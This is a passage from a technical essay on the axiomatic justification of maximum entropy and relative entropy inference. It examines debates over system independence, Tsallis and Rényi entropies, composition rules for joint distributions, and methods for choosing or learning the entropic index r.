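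Karbelkar suggests regarding the prior as a geometric factor that describes the coordinate system, rather than as information of the same kind as a measured average. On this view, one shouldn't use a posterior as the next prior, and all the averages must go into a single calculation from the same starting density. This avoids the conflict between one report and two, but the method no longer revises an earlier estimate, which is what Shore and Johnson designed their operator to do. Dimitrov's argument therefore helps Kullback's rule more than Jaynes's, which uses no prior.

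### Caticha and Giffin's reply

In *Updating Probabilities* (2006), Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and still argue for the logarithmic form of entropy. Caticha had earlier required systems "believed" to be independent to remain so unless the new information gave a reason to change that belief. This is the product rule reading, justified by a rule against unnecessary changes of belief. The 2006 paper replaces that requirement with an axiom about systems "known" to be independent, and imposes the product form as an extra constraint.

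Caticha and Giffin's proof first derives the Rényi family. They suppose that the constraints on the second system determine its posterior completely, and maximise over the distribution of the first. The answer for the first system must be the same whatever posterior the second has. Applying this requirement to a small change in that posterior gives a differential equation for the unknown function of q/p. For two identical systems the solutions are powers, with relative entropy and its reversed form as limiting cases. Karbelkar had already shown that these functions satisfy the axiom and conjectured that no others do, which Caticha and Giffin proved.

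They then argue that r must describe the system rather than the person making the inference, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. Suppose a system on Earth and another in a distant galaxy are known to be independent and have parameters r₁ and r₂. A joint inference with parameter r gives the same results as separate inferences that both use r, so consistency requires r₁ = r = r₂. Any other system on Earth is also independent of the distant one, so it must have the same parameter, and r is a universal constant. They turn to experiment to find its value. Statistical mechanics uses r = 1 and succeeds, by their account without known exceptions, for systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

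The argument for a universal constant needs more than agreement between separate and joint treatment. Someone could use r = 1/2 for one system and r = 2 for the other, and treat the pair by maximising the product of the two separate functions over product distributions. The separate and joint results would always agree, but this person would have no single function from the Rényi family for the pair. Caticha and Giffin can reasonably insist on one, since they want a method that applies to everything, and a pair of systems is itself a system to which the other axioms apply. The argument then depends heavily on this demand for generality, not just on consistency.

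The axiom would be satisfied equally well if everyone used r = 2 for known independent systems, so the choice of r = 1 rests on the success of physics. Jaynes advises looking for a missing constraint when a maximum entropy prediction fails, but if failures don't count against the rule, successes are weaker evidence for it. Supporters of Tsallis entropy also argue that there are exceptions. Even if the evidence from gases is good, it applies to machine components or soldiers lost in a war game only if r is universal. Caticha and Giffin have given a reason to prefer the logarithm, but they haven't derived it from consistency.

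### Other axiom systems

Some other derivations face the same dispute. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, reports that maximum entropy is the only inference process that obeys certain common-sense principles, citing Shore and Johnson, Paris and Vencovská (1990) and Csiszár. He argues that a single principle is enough within a "rather narrow context". Paris and Vencovská's original list, however, includes a principle of independence, which requires treating two events as independent given a third if one knows only their probabilities given the third. Someone who rejects the product rule for the machine has the same reason to reject this principle.

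Csiszár's 1991 axioms offer a way around it. One of his routes to relative entropy requires that imposing some constraints first, and then those together with further ones, should give the same result as imposing them all at the start. This is the improved form of Dimitrov's test, and it doesn't mention independent systems. But it uses a posterior as a prior, so Karbelkar's objection still applies.

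The most recent attempt also avoids joint systems. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, require a method to give the same answer when one relabels a problem, splits it into disjoint parts or describes it more coarsely. This leaves functions of the form Σ q h(q/p), the same class that Shore and Johnson reach before using system independence. A further axiom requires that information about a total and information about its distribution not affect each other. This leaves a family that corresponds to the Rényi rules. A last axiom extends this requirement to weighted totals and leaves only relative entropy. Trésor and colleagues say that this settles Uffink's question "on its own terms".

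The argument depends on that last axiom, and their informal case for it is weak. They imagine inferring how many people occupy each room of a building, and say that learning the total rent from a floor should not change the inferred ratios between the numbers of people in its rooms. Minimising relative entropy itself violates this. Suppose the prior puts one person in each of two rooms, with rents of 1 and 2 per person. When the number of people isn't fixed, relative entropy is usually extended to Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − Σ qᵢ. Minimising this puts y people in the first room and y² in the second, where the total rent determines y. A total rent of 3 gives one person in each room, while a total of 10 gives two and four. The formal axiom avoids this contradiction by allowing a different prior for each set of weights, but the rent example then no longer gives a reason to accept it.

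## The dispute over Tsallis and Rényi entropies

Physicists were maximising other members of the Rényi family long before Jizba and Korbel defended the practice. In 1988 Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalised statistical mechanics based on a quantity that physicists now call the Tsallis entropy:

(1 − Σ qᵢ^r)/(r − 1)

The Rényi entropy, log(Σ qᵢ^r)/(1 − r), is an increasing function of the Tsallis entropy with the same r, so maximizing either under the same constraints gives the same distribution. Both approach Shannon's entropy as r approaches 1. Unlike the Tsallis entropy, the Rényi entropy is additive for independent systems.

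One attraction of these entropies is that maximising them with an ordinary average fixed gives a power law. Suppose x can take any positive value, the prior is uniform and the mean is 1. Maximising Shannon's entropy gives the density exp(−x), under which x exceeds 10 with probability 0.00005. Maximising a Tsallis or Rényi entropy with r = 2/3 gives 2/(1 + x)³, and the probability is 0.008, about 180 times higher. Many natural and social quantities have heavy tails of this kind. Physicists also use these entropies for systems with long-range forces, whose distant parts stay correlated.

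### Structure from the entropy or from the data

In *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) used the Shore–Johnson axioms to criticise this practice. They object to correlations like those in the machine example, which nothing in the data supports. When real systems have correlations or power laws, they hold that this structure should enter through the constraints or the prior, where everyone can see it, and not through the choice of entropy. They also ask why someone who has a full set of data, and can fit r to it, needs a principle for choosing a distribution at all.

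They cite Benoit Mandelbrot's work on language to show that Shannon's entropy can produce power laws. Suppose k is a positive whole number, such as a word's rank in order of frequency, and the mean of log k is known. The maximum entropy solution is then proportional to exp(−η log k), which is k^(−η). Maximizing Shannon's entropy also gives the density 2/(1 + x)³ if the mean of log(1 + x) is known to be 1/2.

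Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, objected that x^(−η) has no finite integral over all positive x for any η. This is true, but it doesn't affect Mandelbrot's case, where k starts at 1, or the version with log(1 + x). His better objection is that, for any entropy and any distribution, one can find constraints under which maximizing that entropy gives that distribution. A constraint on the mean logarithm therefore explains a power law only if there is an independent reason to think the mean logarithm is the average one knows. A value of r picked to give the right tail needs independent support too.

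### Two formulas for the joint distribution

Pressé and colleagues also tried to work out exactly what correlation the Tsallis entropy introduces. Maximising a sum Σ f(wᵢⱼ), given the average of a for one system and of b for the other, leads to

f′(wᵢⱼ) = α + λaᵢ + μbⱼ

They treat wᵢⱼ as a function of uᵢ and vⱼ, and differentiate once with respect to each. Every term on the right depends on at most one of the two systems, so the right side disappears:

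f‴(w) (∂w/∂u)(∂w/∂v) + f″(w) ∂²w/∂u∂v = 0

If w = uv, this becomes w f‴(w) + f″(w) = 0, which leads to Shannon's entropy. If f is instead the Tsallis function, the solutions have the form w^(r−1) = φ(u) + φ(v). To find φ, Pressé and colleagues require the rule to turn into the product as r approaches 1, and they arrive at

w^(r−1) = u^(r−1) + v^(r−1) − 1

The last step is not valid, because a condition on the limit constrains φ very little at any other r. With r = 2, u = (0.7, 0.3) and v = (0.6, 0.4), the rule gives 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Pressé and colleagues allow a constant factor to make the probabilities add up to 1, but these numbers add up to 0, so no factor can do this.

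With r = 2 one can find the right answer directly by minimising the sum of squares. If the systems have n and m states, and no probability comes out negative, the solution is

w = u/m + v/n − 1/(nm)

which here gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The numbers of states appear in this formula, so no rule that uses only u and v can be right in general.

Jizba and Korbel's rule for the joint distribution, which missed the failure rates in the machine example, also fails here. Write U for the Rényi family's function, (Σ qᵢ^r)^(1/(1−r)), of whichever distribution it accompanies. Their rule is

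(wU)^(r−1) = (uU)^(r−1) + (vU)^(r−1) − 1

At r = 2, U is 1 divided by the sum of squares. For the first entry, the right side is 0.7/0.58 + 0.6/0.52 − 1 = 1.361, but the correct joint distribution gives 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. For the Rényi entropy, the multiplier on the first system's constraint has size 1.379 for that system alone but 1.333 in the joint problem, and the rule relies on the two being equal.

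| States of the two systems | Product | Direct maximisation, r = 2 | Rule of Pressé and colleagues | Rule of Jizba and Korbel, rescaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, first | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.413 |
| first, second | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.296 |
| second, first | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.204 |
| second, second | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.087 |

Jizba and Korbel's numbers are close, but they give the two systems' first states probabilities of 0.709 and 0.617, when the constraints require 0.7 and 0.6.

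Pressé and colleagues are still right that the correlation exists. Under the correct r = 2 solution, the probability that the second system is in its first state is 0.571 if the first system is in its first state and 0.667 otherwise, although nothing in the data justifies that difference.

### Tsallis's answer

Supporters of Tsallis's approach have taken different positions on the Shore–Johnson axioms. *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* (2004) called the axioms "extremely natural" and used them to defend a particular way of taking averages. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) said that the Shore–Johnson theorem does not apply to Tsallis's theory, because the theory is meant for systems with strong correlations.

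Tsallis made the second argument at length in 2015. He says the axioms suit systems whose parts we can have information about without knowing how they interact. His test is how the number of possible states grows with the number of parts, N. If the parts are independent and each has two states, there are 2^N states, and Shannon's entropy can grow in proportion to N, as he says thermodynamics requires. If correlations leave only N² states, Shannon's entropy is at most 2 log N, but the Tsallis entropy with r = 1/2 can reach 2(N − 1), which is nearly proportional to N when N is large.

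The requirement that entropy grow in proportion to N may be a good reason to define a physical entropy in a certain way, but it doesn't determine which distribution to infer. With N² equally probable states, exp(H/2) equals N, where H is Shannon's entropy, so this function meets the requirement. Since it increases with H, maximising it always gives the same distribution as maximising H.

Restricting the possible states doesn't require another entropy either. Consider sequences of four bits in which the value changes exactly once, such as 0011 or 1000. Six of the sixteen sequences qualify. Maximising Shannon's entropy over those six makes them equally probable, and the first two bits then agree with probability 2/3. This correlation comes from the restriction on the states. Shore and Johnson's system independence axiom allows it, since the axiom applies only when the prior treats the systems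 as independent, and a prior limited to these six sequences does not.

Tsallis also rejected the complaint that physicists merely fit r to data. For cold atoms in a lattice of laser light, for instance, a formula gives r from the lattice's depth and the atoms' recoil energy. He admitted that r is often fitted, because calculating it requires exact knowledge of the microscopic dynamics, and compared this to astronomers fitting planetary orbits without doubting Newton. The comparison is fair as a defence of the physics, but the axioms address the problem of inferring a distribution from an average. Nobody has to do that when the dynamics already determine the distribution of velocities.

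His quantum example is a chain of magnetic spins at a critical point, where measuring one block of spins affects the rest. Jizba and Korbel describe a similar case with two qubits and one known average, b, of an observable that involves both. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximising Shannon's entropy predicts an entangled state, although an unentangled state would give the same average. Using r of 2 or more avoids this. However, the constraint links the two qubits, so neither reading of system independence applies. Preferring unentangled states whenever the data allow them would be a further requirement.

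In *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (2015), Pressé and colleagues rejected the claim that the axioms don't apply to complex systems and maintained that maximising Shannon's entropy is the least biased way to infer a distribution. According to Oikonomou and Bagci, they stressed that the axioms concern the choice of a function, which comes before maximising it. The 2013 advice from Pressé's group to put known correlations in the constraints or the prior is a more useful reply.

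In *Senses along Which the Entropy Sq Is Unique*, Tsallis (2023) says that Jizba and Korbel's work settled the controversy in his favour. He also says that the title of his 2015 paper was misleading, because his target was Pressé and colleagues' interpretation of the axioms. But Jizba and Korbel's result supports him only under the known-independence reading of the axiom, and r = 2 still produces the unsupported correlation in the table.

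### The 2019 exchange

Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data*, extended the criticism to the Rényi entropy. They claimed that it violates both subset independence and system independence, whereas the Tsallis entropy violates only system independence. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”*, replied that the Rényi entropy violates neither. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019) stood by their claims in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Rényi entropy yields artificial biases’”*. The two sides agreed only about invariance.

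**Uniqueness.** Oikonomou and Bagci accept the Rényi entropy only for r between 0 and 1, where it is concave. Jizba and Korbel answer that concavity is sufficient but not necessary for a unique maximum. They rely on Schur-concavity, meaning that the entropy rises as a distribution becomes more even. Schur-concavity alone doesn't guarantee a single maximum, but their conclusion is correct because, when r is above 1, maximising the Rényi entropy means minimising Σ qᵢ^r, which is strictly convex and so has only one minimum under linear constraints.

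Oikonomou and Bagci respond that when r is above 1, the probabilities can add up to 1 only for certain values of r, which depend on the range of the data. This restriction comes from using the formula for the solution where it would give negative numbers. With a finite number of states, a maximum always exists, and some of its probabilities may be zero.

Oikonomou and Bagci apply a test of subset independence from Livesey and Skilling. It requires that the difference between the entropy's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of two states not depend on the probability of a third. The Tsallis entropy passes because it is a sum over states, but the Rényi entropy fails because it is the logarithm of a sum. Jizba and Korbel object that the test is too strict, because the logarithm changes the Lagrange multipliers but not the maximising distribution.

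They are right, because Shore and Johnson's axioms are conditions on the posterior, which is the same for both entropies. This holds even though the axioms come "before" maximisation. For every r, the solution within a group has the form qᵢ^(r−1) = α + λaᵢ. Dividing by the group's total only rescales α and λ, so treating the group separately gives the same conditional distribution.

Oikonomou and Bagci's numerical counterexample splits the positive numbers at 1 and compares the solution for the whole range with the solutions for the two parts. But they use the same multiplier, 0.1, in all three problems. The problems should share the same information, and the multipliers have to adjust to it. Oikonomou and Bagci also object that a changed multiplier no longer equals the inverse temperature, which may matter in thermodynamics but is irrelevant to the axiom.

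On system independence, Oikonomou and Bagci assume that w = uv. Jizba and Korbel repeat their objection to that step and offer Pressé and colleagues' rule, with a free constant factor, as an alternative. The r = 2 example shows that the rule still fails with a constant factor.

In their reply, Oikonomou and Bagci argue that a composition rule fixes the entropy in advance and leaves nothing for maximisation to determine. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to assuming a product. They add that only a product always reproduces the averages of the separate systems. The distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is a counterexample, because it has the required marginals but isn't a product.

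The last disagreement was about escort averages, which weight each state by qᵢ^r/Σ qⱼ^r instead of by qᵢ. Oikonomou and Bagci say these don't help the Rényi entropy satisfy the axioms. Jizba and Korbel say that Shore and Johnson wrote the axioms for ordinary averages and that extending them to escort averages is an open problem. This matters because some recent work uses escort averages.

### Choosing r from knowledge of the system

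Even if other entropies are admissible, anyone who uses one has to choose r. One approach bases the choice on the structure of the system. Korbel's 2026 review cites a classification of complex systems by how the number of their possible states grows with size. According to a 2026 guide by Ferro, Somazzi and Pos, such growth rates identify only a class of entropy functions that behave alike in large systems, not a single entropy. If r is chosen this way, it counts as knowledge about the system, separate from the data. But anyone who knows which states are possible can put that knowledge in the prior, as with the four bits.

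Jizba and Korbel's example of particles from proton collisions also relies on knowledge of the system. They relate r to the heat capacity of the other particles in a collision and attribute the correlations to a temperature that varies from one collision to the next. Here a prior can also account for the correlations and make their source explicit. Tsallis describes the method, which Christian Beck and E. G. D. Cohen call superstatistics: keep the ordinary exponential distribution but treat its rate β as uncertain.

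Suppose x has density β exp(−βx), and β itself has density β exp(−β). Averaging over β gives 2/(1 + x)³, the same power law as before. If a second quantity y shares the unknown β, the joint density is 6/(1 + x + y)⁴. Someone who sees x = 10 should raise their estimate of y from 1 to 5.5, because a large x suggests a small β.

This joint density is the maximum entropy solution for r = 3/4, while the density of x alone is the solution for r = 2/3. So even though the correlation is genuine in this case, no single r describes both one quantity and a pair, whereas the prior on β describes any number of quantities.

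### Learning r from the data

In *Learn your entropy from informative data*, Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025) want the data to determine r. They add an axiom that a uniform distribution must carry no information about r. The Rényi entropy of n equally probable states is log n for every r, while the Tsallis entropy changes with r, so within the Rényi family the axiom selects the Rényi entropy. They then choose r and the multipliers by maximum likelihood, taking the values that make the observed sample most probable.

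This avoids choosing r by hand, but it solves a different problem from Shore and Johnson's, because an average alone can't determine both λ and r. With a whole sample, r becomes an ordinary shape parameter, and a good fit is evidence about the shape of the distribution. A suitable prior could reproduce any one fitted distribution, but the distribution it gives wouldn't usually change in the same way when the average changed. A good fit over many averages would be a practical reason to use the family, regardless of the axioms.

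Ferro, Somazzi and Pos combine the two approaches in their guide. They recommend checking whether the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the system, and estimating r by maximum likelihood if it doesn't. They accept that correlations are an artefact of the model when someone simply imposes r. Using the example of two economies that may share unseen shocks, they also compare changing the entropy with keeping Shannon's and adding a constraint. They prefer the constraint when one can name the link, and another r when one can't. But as with the machine, choosing a value of r means assuming a particular kind of link.

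Their main test uses chains of 100 bits whose value changes exactly four times, so the number of possible chains grows only as a power of the length. They drew 1,000 values of the number of ones in a chain and estimated an index of 1.82. With the escort averages they use, an index above 1 gives a power-law distribution. The log-likelihood was about 88 higher than for Shannon's entropy, which is overwhelming evidence against an exponential distribution. They take this as a sign that strong system independence fails.

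But they had drawn the values from a power law in the first place. When they instead drew values from the Shannon distribution on the same kind of chain, the estimate was close to 1. The number of possible chains still grew more slowly than exponentially, so the guide is wrong to say that the estimate returns to 1 precisely when growth is exponential. The estimate measures the shape of the sampled distribution, not the number of possible states. The guide also concedes that using escort averages relaxes subset independence, so this model drops one of the axioms that the generalised entropies were supposed to keep.

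In the guide's ecology example, Xu and Brush fitted r separately to the abundances of tree species in each of 49 forest plots in Panama. Their estimates ranged from about 1/2 to 1 and were lower where the soil had more phosphorus. r may therefore be a useful summary of how evenly a forest is divided among species. The estimates don't show that two plots are correlated, because each is based on only one plot.

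*q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), by Dobáš, Garlaschelli and Jizba, instead treats r as a parameter that a modeller can vary. They study networks with a given expected number of links. Shannon's entropy (r = 1) makes the links independent, while other values of r make them dependent and can produce a sudden transition between sparse and dense networks. With three nodes and one expected link, the probability of a complete triangle is 0.047 for r = 1/2, 0.037 for r = 1 and zero for r = 2.

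They describe the framework as "even more agnostic than Shannon's". That is fair if it means leaving r open, but a modeller who sets r = 2 has ruled out triangles without any evidence against them. In this model, a network's probability depends only on its number of links, so choosing r amounts to choosing a distribution for that number. A prior on the number of links could produce exactly the same networks, and the modeller could defend it with evidence about how much the density of real networks varies.
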